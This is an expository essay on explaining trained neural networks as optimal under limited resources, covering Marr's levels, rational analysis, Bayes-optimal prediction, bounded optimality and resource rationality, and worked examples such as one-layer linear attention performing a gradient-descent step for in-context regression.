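# Explaining trained neural networks as optimal under limited resources

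## What it means to explain behaviour as optimal

An optimality explanation accounts for a system's behaviour by showing that the behaviour is the best way, or close to the best way, to reach some goal in some environment. Biologists explain animal foraging this way, economists explain purchases, and cognitive scientists have explained forgetting, reasoning and perception. More recently, researchers have applied the approach to neural networks, which are computer programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A perfect reasoner with endless memory and time is often a poor description of a mind or a network, so many researchers look for the best that a system could do with the memory, time and computation it has.

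### Marr's three levels

The usual starting point is the neuroscientist David Marr (1982), who held that we have to understand any information-processing machine at three levels. His example was a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, we ask what the machine computes and why. The register adds rather than multiplies because of what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total shouldn't depend on the order of the goods, or change if the customer splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. Marr pointed out that only addition meets all these conditions. At the algorithmic level, we ask how the register represents numbers and what procedure it uses to add them. For instance, it might use Arabic numerals and add the digits from right to left, carrying where necessary. At the implementation level,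 we ask how a physical device carries out the algorithm. The register does so with wires and transistors, but a child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm.

The levels constrain one another only loosely, since many algorithms compute the same thing and many devices can run the same algorithm. Marr still gave priority to the computational level. He wrote that studying perception through neurons alone is like studying bird flight through feathers alone, because feathers make sense only to someone who knows aerodynamics. Optimality explanations start at the computational level, but they can't explain everything. For example, Marr noted that the afterimage of a light bulb comes from the physical mechanism of vision, so it can be explained without a theory of what vision is for.

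### Rational analysis

Marr worked on vision, and the psychologist John Anderson applied the idea to memory and thought. His method, called rational analysis, derives behaviour from a goal and an environment by assuming that the behaviour is nearly optimal. *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis* (Anderson, 1988) sets out six steps for doing this.

1. State precisely what the goals of the cognitive system are.
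2. Build a formal model of the environment to which the system has adapted.
3. Assume as little as possible about the costs of computation.
4. Derive the behaviour that would be optimal under these assumptions.
5. Check the prediction against the experimental literature.
6. If the prediction is off, revise the assumptions and repeat.

Anderson treated optimality as an empirical hypothesis, to be judged by how well theories that assume it predict behaviour. He did not base the method on evolution, because evolution often fails to optimise.

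Anderson's main example was human memory. A memory system, like a library catalogue, cannot determine which item will be needed next; at best it can estimate a probability for each. Looking at an item takes effort, and finding a needed one brings a gain. The best policy is therefore to go through memories from the most to the least probable and stop when the probability times the gain falls below the effort of looking. How well an item should be remembered then depends on how the probability of needing it changes with time, which is a fact about the world. Anderson used a model of library loans to derive that this probability should fall as a power function of the time since the last use, steeply at first and then ever more slowly. Human forgetting has roughly that shape.

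In *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition*, Chater and Oaksford (1999) reported that *New York Times* headlines follow the predicted curve, with the chance that a headline names Saddam Hussein falling as a power function of the days since one last did. Stronger evidence came from an experiment in which people memorised strings of digits and the experimenters varied how often a test followed each delay. The forgetting curves moved closer to the new pattern of need but did not match it exactly. At the time of the review, researchers still disagreed about whether the power law of forgetting is partly an artefact of averaging across people.

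The method was attractive because, as Anderson (1991) put it in *Is human cognition adaptive?*, its predictions come from the statistics of the environment and not from assumptions about the structure of the mind. Researchers can measure how often headlines repeat a name, but they can't directly observe the mind's retrieval mechanisms.

### The best possible predictor

A loss is a number that scores a prediction against what happened, with lower scores being better. The expected loss is the average loss over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. With unlimited computation, the best predictor for a given data distribution is the one with the lowest expected loss, called the Bayes-optimal predictor.

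Suppose urn A holds eight red balls and two blue ones, and urn B holds two red and eight blue. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, keeps the choice secret, and draws three balls, putting each back before the next draw. They come out red, red, blue. Urn A yields that sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and urn B with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. Before the draws, each urn had a probability of 0.5 (the prior). Bayes' rule now gives urn A a probability of 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8 (the posterior). The optimal predictor averages the two urns' probabilities of red, weighting each by that urn's posterior, so it gives the next ball a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of being red.

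A simpler option may be to settle on urn A and forecast 0.8. Whether that is worse depends on the loss. Most of the networks discussed here train on log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened, measured in bits if the logarithm has base two. Three ways of forecasting have the following scores, averaged over all the occasions when the draws come out red, red, blue.

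| Way of forecasting | Probability given to red | Expected log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the draws | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| Settle on urn A | 0.80 | 0.962 |
| Average over both urns | 0.68 | 0.904 |

Which behaviour is optimal depends on the loss, so calling behaviour optimal without naming the loss tells the reader very little. If only the number of right guesses counts and red comes up 68% of the time, the best policy is to say "red" every time, which is right 68% of the time. Saying "red" at random 68% of the time is right only 56% of the time. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026), which studies networks that predict the cells of a grid, makes the same comparison at odds of nine to one, where always naming the likelier outcome scores 90% and sampling scores 82%. For predicting the value of an unknown function, the target in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) is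 the posterior mean, which is the average of the possible values weighted by their posterior probabilities.

### Networks and their training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually proceeds by gradient descent. The training program runs the network on some data, computes the loss, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats. A language model is a network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It is trained mainly to predict the next token.

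The transformer is the standard architecture for language models. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The length of each list is the network's width, and the number of layers is its depth. In each layer, attention brings information to each position from earlier ones, using a weighted average whose weighting depends on what the positions contain. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. The context length is the number of tokens the transformer can take in at once. Width, depth, context length and training length are limited resources, and some analyses also include the overall size of the weights, called their norm.

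In-context learning is a network's use of examples in its input to solve a new task without any change to its weights. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss et al., 2025) describes a training loop that produces it. Each iteration clears the network's context, draws a task at random (say, a coin of unknown bias), generates a sequence of tosses, and takes a gradient step to lower the log loss on that sequence. The weights can store a procedure for working out a coin's bias from its tosses, but not the bias of the next coin, because it is new each time.

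There is a short argument that this procedure should be Bayesian. The Bayes-optimal predictor averages the predictions for all possible coins, weighting each coin by its posterior probability given the tosses so far. The expected log loss of any other predictor is higher than this by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so the Bayes-optimal predictor minimises the training objective. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a trained network will match this predictor, provided that some setting of its weights can express it and training fully converges.

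On easy problems the match can be very close. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) in effect ran the urn example on a two-layer transformer, replacing the urns with coins that came up 1 with probability 0.2 or 0.8. They trained a second transformer on coins of every bias between 0 and 1, then tested both on the two original kinds of coin. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. For two exact Bayesian predictors with the corresponding priors, the difference was 2.290 bits.

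Networks are easier to analyse this way than people are, because engineers write down a network's training objective, while a psychologist has to conjecture the goal of memory. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses this point as the basis for applying Marr's levels to language models. In small experiments, researchers write the environment too. The advantage shrinks with scale. As Genewein and colleagues note, the largest models train on a distribution that nobody knows explicitly, and no one can compute the exact optimum to compare them with.

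### When behaviour falls short of the optimum

Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that people facing the urn problem usually revised their probabilities by less than Bayes' theorem prescribes. As a rough rule, people need between two and five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should, according to Edwards (2013) in *Conservatism in human information processing*. Every language model compared in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) also updated too little, although the larger ones came closer to Bayes' rule.

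Small transformers also fall short on a harder problem. In another of Feder and Urbanke's experiments, each token stood for a pair of symbols, and the table linking pairs to tokens was hidden and changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayes-optimal predictor lost 0.038 bits per prediction more than a predictor that knew the source exactly. Measured against the same predictor, two-layer transformers lost 0.134 and 0.143 bits more, slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer transformers lost only 0.040 bits more, but they had trained on four times as many sequences, so it is unclear from these figures alone whether the small networks needed more layers or more training.

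Sometimes the theorist has misidentified the problem. In one reasoning task, people see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, and must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 2 on the other. The logically correct choice is the A and the 7. As few as 4% of people choose that pair, while 46% choose the A and the 2. Chater and Oaksford propose that people treat the task as one of gathering informative evidence in a world where most properties are rare. To test whether falling saucepans clang, it makes sense to go and check when you hear a clang, but hardly any sense to check when you hear nothing. Their model implied that choices should change when the properties are common, and experiments found that they did.

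Language models provide a parallel. When asked to count the letters in a list, OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023, was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29. This difference is bizarre for a system meant to count, but less so for one trained to predict text, where Ku and colleagues suggest that 30 presumably appears more often than 29.

Redescribing the problem helps much less with the urns, where the experimenter has fixed the goal, the prior and the contents and told the subjects all three. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, keep the optimisation and add the limits: they ask how a mind can best use the resources it has. They prefer this to giving up on optimality and cataloguing the rules of thumb that people follow because, they argue, psychologists have proposed so many that it is often hard to predict which one a person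 will use in a new situation.

*The Bayesian brain*, a chapter of the textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, shows how this might work for the urns. Suppose there is a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving one's beliefs away from the prior. The optimal response is then Bayes' rule with the probability of the draws under each urn raised to the power 1/(1 + λ), which discounts the evidence. In the example above, a λ of 1 lowers the posterior for urn A from 0.8 to 0.67 and the forecast of red from 0.68 to 0.60. The expected log loss rises by only 0.02 bits, so even a small penalty on updating could make it worthwhile to update less.

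Researchers now take a similar approach to transformers. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explicitly applies rational analysis to them and includes computational constraints in the definition. In *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (2026), the limit is context length, so the theory describes the best predictor that sees only the last k tokens rather than a perfect predictor. The statistics of text from trained transformers closely match this theory across a wide range of context sizes.

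An engineer chooses the limit k before training starts, whereas a theorist studying human subjects sets λ by fitting it to the behaviour to be explained. A free λ can fit any degree of under-reaction, from none to complete indifference to the draws. The only error in weighing the evidence that it rules out is over-reaction. Chater and Oaksford raised a further difficulty for optimality accounts in general, which is that a system may score close to the optimum without behaving like it. For example, two routes through the same set of cities can be almost equally short but visit them in very different orders. A theorist who can choose the limit after seeing the behaviour, and attribute any remaining mismatch to imperfect optimisation, can therefore fit a wide range of behaviour. This leaves open whether adding limits restores the predictive power of optimality accounts or lets them fit anything.

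## Bounded rationality, bounded optimality and resource rationality

Several theories describe how to reason well with limited resources, and they differ in how much they predict. Bounded rationality, the oldest, requires only that a behaviour be within the reach of the person or machine that produces it. Bounded optimality, resource rationality and computational rationality also require the behaviour to come from the best procedure that the person or machine could use.

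### Simon's satisficing

Economists have traditionally assumed that people know their options, have consistent preferences and can calculate which option is best. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed replacing this "economic man" with someone who has a real organism's information and ability to calculate. He pointed out that some constraints lie inside the organism. A limit on how much people can compute restricts their options just as a limit on how fast they can run does.

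Simon suggested that people often look for an option that is good enough, a strategy now known as satisficing. The chooser sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that reaches it. For example, someone selling a house might accept any price of $15,000 or more. $25,000 would be better than $16,000, but the seller may have to answer each offer before seeing the next. Simon also tried a search of this kind on two chess positions. He estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a game could be played in about 10²⁴ ways. By looking only for lines that led to a clearly won position, he could limit the search to fewer than 100.

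Satisficing is sometimes also the optimal policy. Suppose the offers for the house are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and waiting for another one costs the seller $1,250. If the seller already has an offer of $15,000, the next has a one-in-two chance of being higher, and if it is higher, the average improvement is $2,500. The expected gain from waiting is therefore $1,250, the same as the cost, so $15,000 is the best aspiration level. If waiting cost only $450, the best level would be $17,000. Lieder and Griffiths cite a more general result by Caplin and colleagues, who showed that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is optimal for certain problems in which information is costly.

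Simon did not claim that people set their aspiration levels this well. He wrote that their shortcuts may not be the best, even among those simple enough for them to carry out. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) acknowledged that a theorist who assumes perfect rationality can predict behaviour from the environment alone, while one who assumes bounded rationality also needs facts about the person. He thought this disadvantage worth accepting, partly because the evidence that people maximise was weaker than it looked. People buy less of a good when its price rises, as maximisers would. But the economist Gary Becker had pointed out that many other decision rules, including irrational ones, lead to the same result, because the price rise changes what people can afford.

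The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the term as now covering a wide range of accounts that depart from perfect rationality. A theorist who calls someone boundedly rational can therefore predict very little without also saying which procedure the person follows.

### The best program a machine can run

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian set out a standard that a real machine could meet. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. No machine can do this in a complex environment, because working out the best action takes time and the world changes in the meantime. Finding the right answer eventually is not enough. Their example is a chess program that always chooses the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too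 long.

Their definition starts with a machine M and the finite set of programs that M can run. Each program produces a behaviour, which is a rule that gives an action at every moment for everything the agent has perceived so far. The action may be to do nothing while the program is still computing. A behaviour is feasible if some program produces it on M, and in time. Given an environment E and a utility function, each program l has a value V(l, M, E), the expected utility of what happens when M runs it. The bounded-optimal program is

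l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run,

where "argmax" means the choice that makes the quantity largest. To define perfect rationality, one takes the maximum over all behaviours instead, feasible or not. A finite set of programs always contains a best one, so some program is certain to meet the standard.

Russell and Subramanian illustrated the idea with a machine that reads the postcodes on letters. Letters arrive at random times, and the machine has to deal with each one before the next arrives. Slower neural networks read more accurately, but a network gives no answer until it finishes. If the next letter arrives first, the current one goes to the reject bin. The machine can also run several networks in turn and use the answer of the best one that has finished. In a simulation with 40 networks, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network when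 roughly six letters arrived per minute, with no extra hardware. Running a quick network first secured an answer in case the next letter came early, which helped more when arrival times varied more.

The best program for a machine does not always take the best action. In the letter-sorting example, some letters allow just enough time for a slow, accurate network, but the program runs a quick network first, so the slow one can't finish. The program has no information about how much time each letter allows, so it runs the same sequence on every letter and gets some of them wrong. A single bad action is therefore no evidence that a program isn't bounded optimal. Showing that requires finding another program that would do better on average on the same machine. The definition carries over to neural networks if we treat the architecture as the machine and the weights as the program, since one setting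 of the weights has to serve every input.

It is hard to prove that a program is exactly the best, and a slightly faster machine might have a different best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has it if there are constants k and n₀ such that

V\*(l, kM, n) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n), for every rival program l′ and every n > n₀.

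Here n measures how complex the environment is, V\* is the lowest value a program gets in any environment of that complexity, and kM is a copy of M that is k times faster or has k times the memory. The program can match every rival in the worst case if its machine is better by a constant factor. Computer scientists also ignore constant factors when they rank algorithms by how their running time grows. Ignoring them makes general proofs possible. For instance, a program that tries solutions designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds and so on can cope with any deadline if its machine is a few times faster. The weaker property predicts much less about behaviour, because a program can have it while wasting three quarters of its machine's time.

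### A limit or a price

A theorist can describe limited computation as a hard limit, such as a deadline, or as a penalty for each unit used. Russell and Subramanian treated both. With a known deadline, the best program runs the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. With a penalty of c per second, it runs the procedure that maximizes quality minus c times running time.

A deadline and a fixed penalty per second can lead to different choices. In one of their examples, the machine has three procedures, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. A six-second deadline selects the middle one, but no penalty subtracted from quality for each second would select it on its own. The slowest procedure is best if the penalty is below 0.1, the quickest is the best of the three if it is above 0.1, and all three tie at exactly 0.1. If the middle procedure had a quality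 of 0.55, a penalty of 0.1 would select it.

A time limit and a penalty per second of computation can always be set to select the same running time if each extra second brings a smaller gain than the one before. Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Computational rationality*, draw this case as a curve of benefits that flattens out and a straight line of penalties. The best time to stop is where the curve is furthest above the line, because there the gain from one more second equals the penalty for it. In the postcode simulation, a network that ran for time t had an accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t). If networks of every running time were available, a limit of two seconds and a penalty of 0.149 per second would both select the network that runs for two seconds.

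Two explanations that fit the original behaviour equally well can make different predictions when the task changes. Suppose the handwriting gets worse, so that accuracy rises with 0.45t instead of 0.9t. The machine would still run for two seconds under a two-second limit, but its best running time would be about 2.5 seconds under a penalty of 0.149 per second. A standard transformer's depth is a hard limit, like the two-second one, because the model runs all its layers for every token, however easy the token is to predict.

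### Resource rationality

Resource rationality is bounded optimality applied to minds. Lieder and Griffiths set it out in an article that the journal printed with other researchers' commentaries and a reply. The brain B takes the place of the machine. It has a limited set of basic operations, which might include counting and recalling but not applying Bayes' theorem. Each operation takes time, and the world keeps changing in the meantime. The best mind is

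m* = argmax E[u(life)], over all minds m that B could support,

where E[...] is an expected value and u(life) is the utility of the whole life that the mind would lead in its environment.

Nobody can work out the best policy for a whole life, so Lieder and Griffiths divide life into episodes and look for the best heuristic, or simple procedure, for a single decision:

h* = argmax ( E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)] ), over all heuristics h that B can run.

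Here t is the time the heuristic takes, ρ is the amount of mental resources it ties up, and λ is the value per unit of time that one unit of those resources would have elsewhere. The first formula needs no cost term because thinking longer about one decision already leaves less of the agent's life for the others. A calculation for a single episode leaves out that loss, so the cost term accounts for it.

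The theorist should therefore derive the value of λ from what else the person could be doing. If the theorist instead chooses λ to match the behaviour, as with the penalty on updating in the urn problem, then λ is a fitted parameter.

The third formula allows for ignorance. People don't know exactly what their environment is like; they have only some information i about it, from their own experience, from other people and from evolution. The best heuristic given that information is

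h* = argmax E( E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)] | i ), over the same heuristics,

where the outer average runs over all the environments that are possible given i. A heuristic can be the best by this formula and still do badly in the real environment, if past experience was misleading. The formula is more realistic than the second one, but it gives the theorist another assumption to adjust.

Lieder and Griffiths turn these ideas into a method with five steps.

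1. Describe some aspect of thinking as a problem and its ideal solution.
2. Propose a class of algorithms that the mind might use to approximate the solution, with the cost of running them and the benefit of greater accuracy.
3. Find the algorithm in that class with the best balance of cost and accuracy.
4. Test its predictions against data.
5. If they are off, revise the problem or the assumed limits and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

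The main change from Anderson's rational analysis is that the costs of computation are now central to the theory. Anderson assumed as little as possible about them. The last step also allows a theorist to stop while people still fall well short of the predicted optimum, and conclude that they are not fully resource-rational.

One such shortfall comes from experiments in which people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right. A standard model of this task adds up the evidence for each side until the difference passes a threshold. Bogacz and colleagues derived the threshold that earns the most reward per unit of time, and Holmes and Cohen found that people gather more evidence than that before deciding. The threshold was derived by maximising reward, without fitting it to people's choices, so the theory could fail this test. Lieder and Griffiths themselves write that it is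 too early to know how resource-rational people are.

### Computational rationality

In *Computational Rationality*, Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) also apply bounded optimality to psychology. They chose a new name because many people associate "bounded rationality" with rejecting optimality. A theory in their framework specifies a machine, a utility function and the environments to which the agent has adapted, and then derives the best program. These environments may differ from the laboratory task. The framework gives four kinds of explanation.

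| | Adapted to the task itself | Adapted to other environments |
|---|---|---|
| No limits on computation | Optimality | Ecological optimality |
| Limits on computation | Bounded optimality | Ecological bounded optimality |

Anderson's account of forgetting, for example, belongs at the top right because it relies on the environment outside the laboratory and makes hardly any assumptions about limits. Lewis and colleagues recommend that theorists check whether the simpler explanations fail. Behaviour that matches the unlimited optimum for the task provides no evidence of a limit.

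They also insist that a theorist select the best program only by its utility, not by how well it fits the data. In one of their examples, people had to respond to a tone by speaking and to a visual pattern by pressing a button. They earned more points for speed but lost points if they responded in the wrong order. The theorists compared two machines, one that can select only a single response at a time and one that can select several at once. For each machine, they derived the program that would earn the most points and compared its reaction times with people's. The goal was the same for both machines, so the comparison was between their limits.

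This rule restricts the theorist's choice of program but not of machine, and Lewis and colleagues allow data to set some of the machine's parameters. In an editorial, Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) add that when a prediction fails, the theorist should revise the assumed limits and keep the assumption of optimality. Anderson had left that assumption open to refutation.

Gershman and colleagues use "computational rationality" more broadly, to include agents that decide for themselves how long to think (metareasoning). One such system gave advice on emergencies in which a patient had trouble breathing. As it narrowed down the patient's likely condition, it kept estimating whether further computation would be worth the delay. When the estimated benefit fell to zero, it stopped and recommended an action.

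### Being optimal without computing the optimum

Metareasoning seems to lead to a regress, because deciding how long to think also takes thought, and one must then decide how long to spend on that, and so on. The statistician I. J. Good defined a kind of rationality that maximises expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating. Russell and Subramanian objected that finding the best deliberation for a single decision can be harder than making the decision.

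The regress disappears if an agent can be optimal without computing the optimum. Lewis and colleagues distinguish the computation needed to find the best program from the computation needed to run it. Only the second uses the agent's resources, even if a theorist needs weeks of calculation to identify the program. If the program includes some metareasoning, the time this takes counts like any other computation. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution, learning and childhood development have already done most of the searching for people, who can usually rely on a simple rule. In a neural network, gradient descent does the searching during training, and the trained network only runs the resulting program.

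This answer moves the difficulty to the search process, which may fail to find the best program. Lieder and Griffiths accept that evolution and learning have limits too, so they don't expect people's heuristics to be perfect. Russell and Subramanian proved that if each learned procedure in a program is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is accurate to within δ, then the whole program's value is at most ε + 2δ below the optimum. They assume a learning algorithm that gets each procedure within ε.

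### Deciding from a few samples

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done*, worked out how much thinking is worthwhile in a simple case. Suppose someone has to choose between A and B, and given the evidence, A has a 0.7 probability of being right. As in the urn example, the best policy is to always choose the more likely option, which is right 70% of the time. But suppose the person can't access this probability directly and can only draw samples from the distribution. To draw a sample, they imagine one way the world might be and note which option would be right. After k samples, they choose the option that was right in the majority of them.

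Let q be the probability that the majority favours A. The person is right with probability 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). With one sample, q is 0.7 and the accuracy is 0.58. With three, q is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784 and the accuracy is 0.614. If acting takes one unit of time and each sample takes c units, the number of right answers per unit of time with k samples is the accuracy divided by 1 + kc.

| Samples | Accuracy | Right answers per unit of time, c = 0.25 | c = 0.10 | c = 0.01 |
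|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.464 | 0.527 | 0.574 |
| 3 | 0.614 | 0.351 | 0.472 | 0.596 |
| 7 | 0.650 | 0.236 | 0.382 | 0.607 |

When a sample costs 0.01, the best policy is to take seven. At intermediate costs such as 0.10, the best policy is to take one, and at 0.25 it is to guess blindly and move on to the next decision. If the only options are one sample and three, three are better at 0.01 and one is better at 0.25.

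The example also shows how a limit on time determines how much accuracy further thinking must add to be worthwhile. When c is 0.01, the best policy earns 0.607 right answers per unit of time, so the time needed for two more samples could instead produce about 0.012 right answers. Going from five samples to seven is worthwhile because it raises accuracy by 0.015, but going from seven to nine is not, because it raises accuracy by only 0.011.

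Vul and colleagues wanted to explain why people's answers often look Bayesian on average but not individually. In one study, people heard how long a cake had been in the oven and predicted its total baking time. The median answer was close to the Bayes-optimal one, but individual answers were spread much like the posterior distribution, as if each person had considered only one or a few possible cakes. Differences in what people know about cakes could also produce this spread, but other experiments make them less likely to be the only cause, because when the same person guesses twice, the errors in the two guesses are largely independent.

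Vul and colleagues argued that drawing only a couple of samples may be the best use of limited time. They were replying to critics who had said that people who use so few samples are not doing Bayesian inference in any useful sense. They averaged over all degrees of certainty from 0.5 to 1 and assumed that a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains. Under these assumptions, one sample was best whenever acting took less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample. If wrong answers lose nothing, drawing no samples can be best.

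The payoff also matters in the example above. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing earns nothing on average. With this payoff, and with each sample taking 0.25 units of time, drawing three samples earns 0.130 points per unit of time and drawing one earns 0.128. An experimenter can set the payoff, but to predict how many samples a particular person will draw, a theorist also needs an independent estimate of how long that person takes to draw one.

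## The best function a given architecture can compute

To apply Russell and Subramanian's definition to a neural network, with the architecture as the machine and the weights as the program, we also need an environment and a utility. The environment is the training distribution, and the utility is the loss with its sign reversed. Let L(θ) be the expected loss of a network with weights θ, averaged over the whole training distribution. The best weights are

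θ\* = argmin L(θ), over all weight settings θ that the architecture allows,

where "argmin" means the choice that makes the quantity smallest. The architecture's optimum is the function that the network computes with these weights.

A trained network can do worse than the Bayes-optimal predictor because its architecture can't compute that predictor, or because training didn't find the best weights. Two differences separate these causes:

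capacity gap = L(θ\*) − L(Bayes)

training gap = L(trained) − L(θ\*)

Here L(Bayes) is the loss of the Bayes-optimal predictor and L(trained) is the loss of the trained network. The two gaps add up to the network's excess loss, and neither can be negative. A theorist can calculate the capacity gap from the architecture and the task alone, with no fitted parameters. If the training gap is large, the architecture's limits explain only part of what the network does.

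### Limits and prices in a network

Several resources could make a network fall short.

| Resource | What it restricts | Gap it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | How many computations the network can do one after another | Capacity |
| Width | How many numbers each position can pass to the next layer | Capacity |
| Numerical precision | How finely the network can distinguish values | Capacity |
| Context length | How many tokens the network can take in at once | Capacity, if the Bayes-optimal predictor sees more |
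| Weight norm | How large the weights can be overall | Capacity |
| Tokens generated before answering | How many times the network can run on its own output | Capacity |
| Training data and steps | How thoroughly training can search for good weights | Training |

Like depth, width, precision and context length are hard limits for a finished network. An engineer designing a network can increase its depth or width, but doing so takes more compute. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, analyse a transformer whose compute is proportional to its depth times the square of its width, so doubling the width takes as much compute as quadrupling the depth.

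Training usually penalizes a large weight norm rather than capping it. For example, *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. The engineer sets the penalty's coefficient before training rather than fitting it. The engineer may also set a hard limit on the number of generated tokens, or someone may pay for each one.

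Training data and steps are not part of the architecture, so a shortage of them widens the training gap. Defining the optimum as the best weights that a particular training run could reach would count every failure of training as a resource limit, which would make the explanation almost impossible to disprove.

In the model that Bordelon and colleagues solved, the loss is approximately a sum of four terms, which shrink as powers of depth, width, context length and training time respectively. The depth and width terms belong to the capacity gap, and the time term belongs to the training gap. The context term is harder to assign to either gap, because some of that loss would remain for any predictor that saw equally few examples.

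### The best single layer for linear regression

We can work out the architecture's optimum by hand in one simple case. Each sequence has a hidden slope w. The network receives n examples, each an input xᵢ with its answer yᵢ = w·xᵢ, and must then predict w·x for a new input x. The slope and all the inputs are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. The loss is the squared error. The Bayes-optimal predictor divides y₁ by x₁ to get w exactly, so its error is 0.

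The network has one layer of linear attention. Ordinary attention scores how well the tokens match and uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Linear attention uses the raw scores. If each example is a single token (xᵢ, yᵢ), the layer multiplies x by an estimate of the slope that has the form

a·Σxᵢ² + b·Σxᵢyᵢ + c·Σyᵢ²,

where Σ means a sum over the examples and the network's weights determine a, b and c.

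The terms with a and c can only do harm. If w changes sign, so do all the answers yᵢ. The correct estimate then changes sign, and so does Σxᵢyᵢ, but the sums of squares stay the same. Since w is equally likely to be positive or negative, the sums of squares carry no information about its sign and only add error. The best layer therefore has a = c = 0. Writing b as η/n, its estimate is

(η/n)·Σxᵢyᵢ.

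This estimate is the result of one step of gradient descent on half the mean squared error over the examples, starting from a slope of zero. The gradient there is −(1/n)·Σxᵢyᵢ, so a step of size η gives exactly this estimate. The network computes the step as it processes the examples, without changing its own weights.

The best step size follows from a short calculation.

1. Let m be the average of the xᵢ². Since yᵢ = w·xᵢ, the estimate equals η·m·w.
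2. The prediction is therefore off by w·x·(1 − ηm). Both w² and x² average 1, so the expected squared error is the average of (1 − ηm)².
3. For standard normal inputs, m averages 1 and m² averages (n + 2)/n. The expected squared error is 1 − 2η + η²(n + 2)/n.
4. This is smallest at η = n/(n + 2), where it equals 2/(n + 2).

With ten examples, the best step size is 5/6 and the remaining error is 1/6. Always answering zero would give an error of 1. The Bayes-optimal predictor makes no error, so the capacity gap is the full 1/6.

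The layer can't recover w exactly because it would have to divide by m, which varies from one sequence to the next, and it can't divide. Suppose w is 2 and there are three examples, so the best step size is 0.6. If the inputs are 1, −2 and 1, then m is 2 and the layer estimates the slope as 2.4. If they are 0.5, −0.5 and 1, then m is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.6. A step size of 1 would be right on average, but with ten examples its error would be 0.2. Shrinking every estimate a little reduces the error on sequences with large inputs.

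*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proved the general result for inputs of any dimension and noisy answers. With noise, the Bayes-optimal predictor is ridge regression, which fits the examples while keeping the estimated slopes small. Ridge regression requires inverting a matrix, the counterpart of dividing by m, and one layer of linear attention can't do that either.

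Their proof also shows that a layer's loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between its estimate and the optimal one, so the training gap equals that average squared distance. In the example, a layer that had learned a step size of 1 would have a training gap of 0.2 − 1/6 = 1/30. A small training gap therefore guarantees that the network's estimates are close to the optimal ones on average, at least on the training distribution. Chater and Oaksford's worry that a system may score close to the optimum without behaving like it does not arise there.

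### More dimensions and other targets

With d-dimensional inputs, each direction has its own slope. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) gives n/(n + d + 1) as the best step size for estimating all the slopes from n noiseless examples. The remaining error is (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) of the error from always answering zero. With five dimensions, the layer needs 30 examples to reduce this fraction to 1/6, while the Bayes-optimal predictor makes no error with only five.

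If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer uses a different step size for each direction, which is called preconditioning. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) derived these step sizes in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*. The sizes depend on both the variances of the inputs and the number of examples. Suppose there are two directions, with variances of 1 and 4. With unlimited examples, the best step sizes are 1 and 0.25, the inverses of the variances. With ten examples, they are about 0.63 and 0.20. The step for the lower-variance direction shrinks more because chance correlations with the other direction disturb its estimate more.

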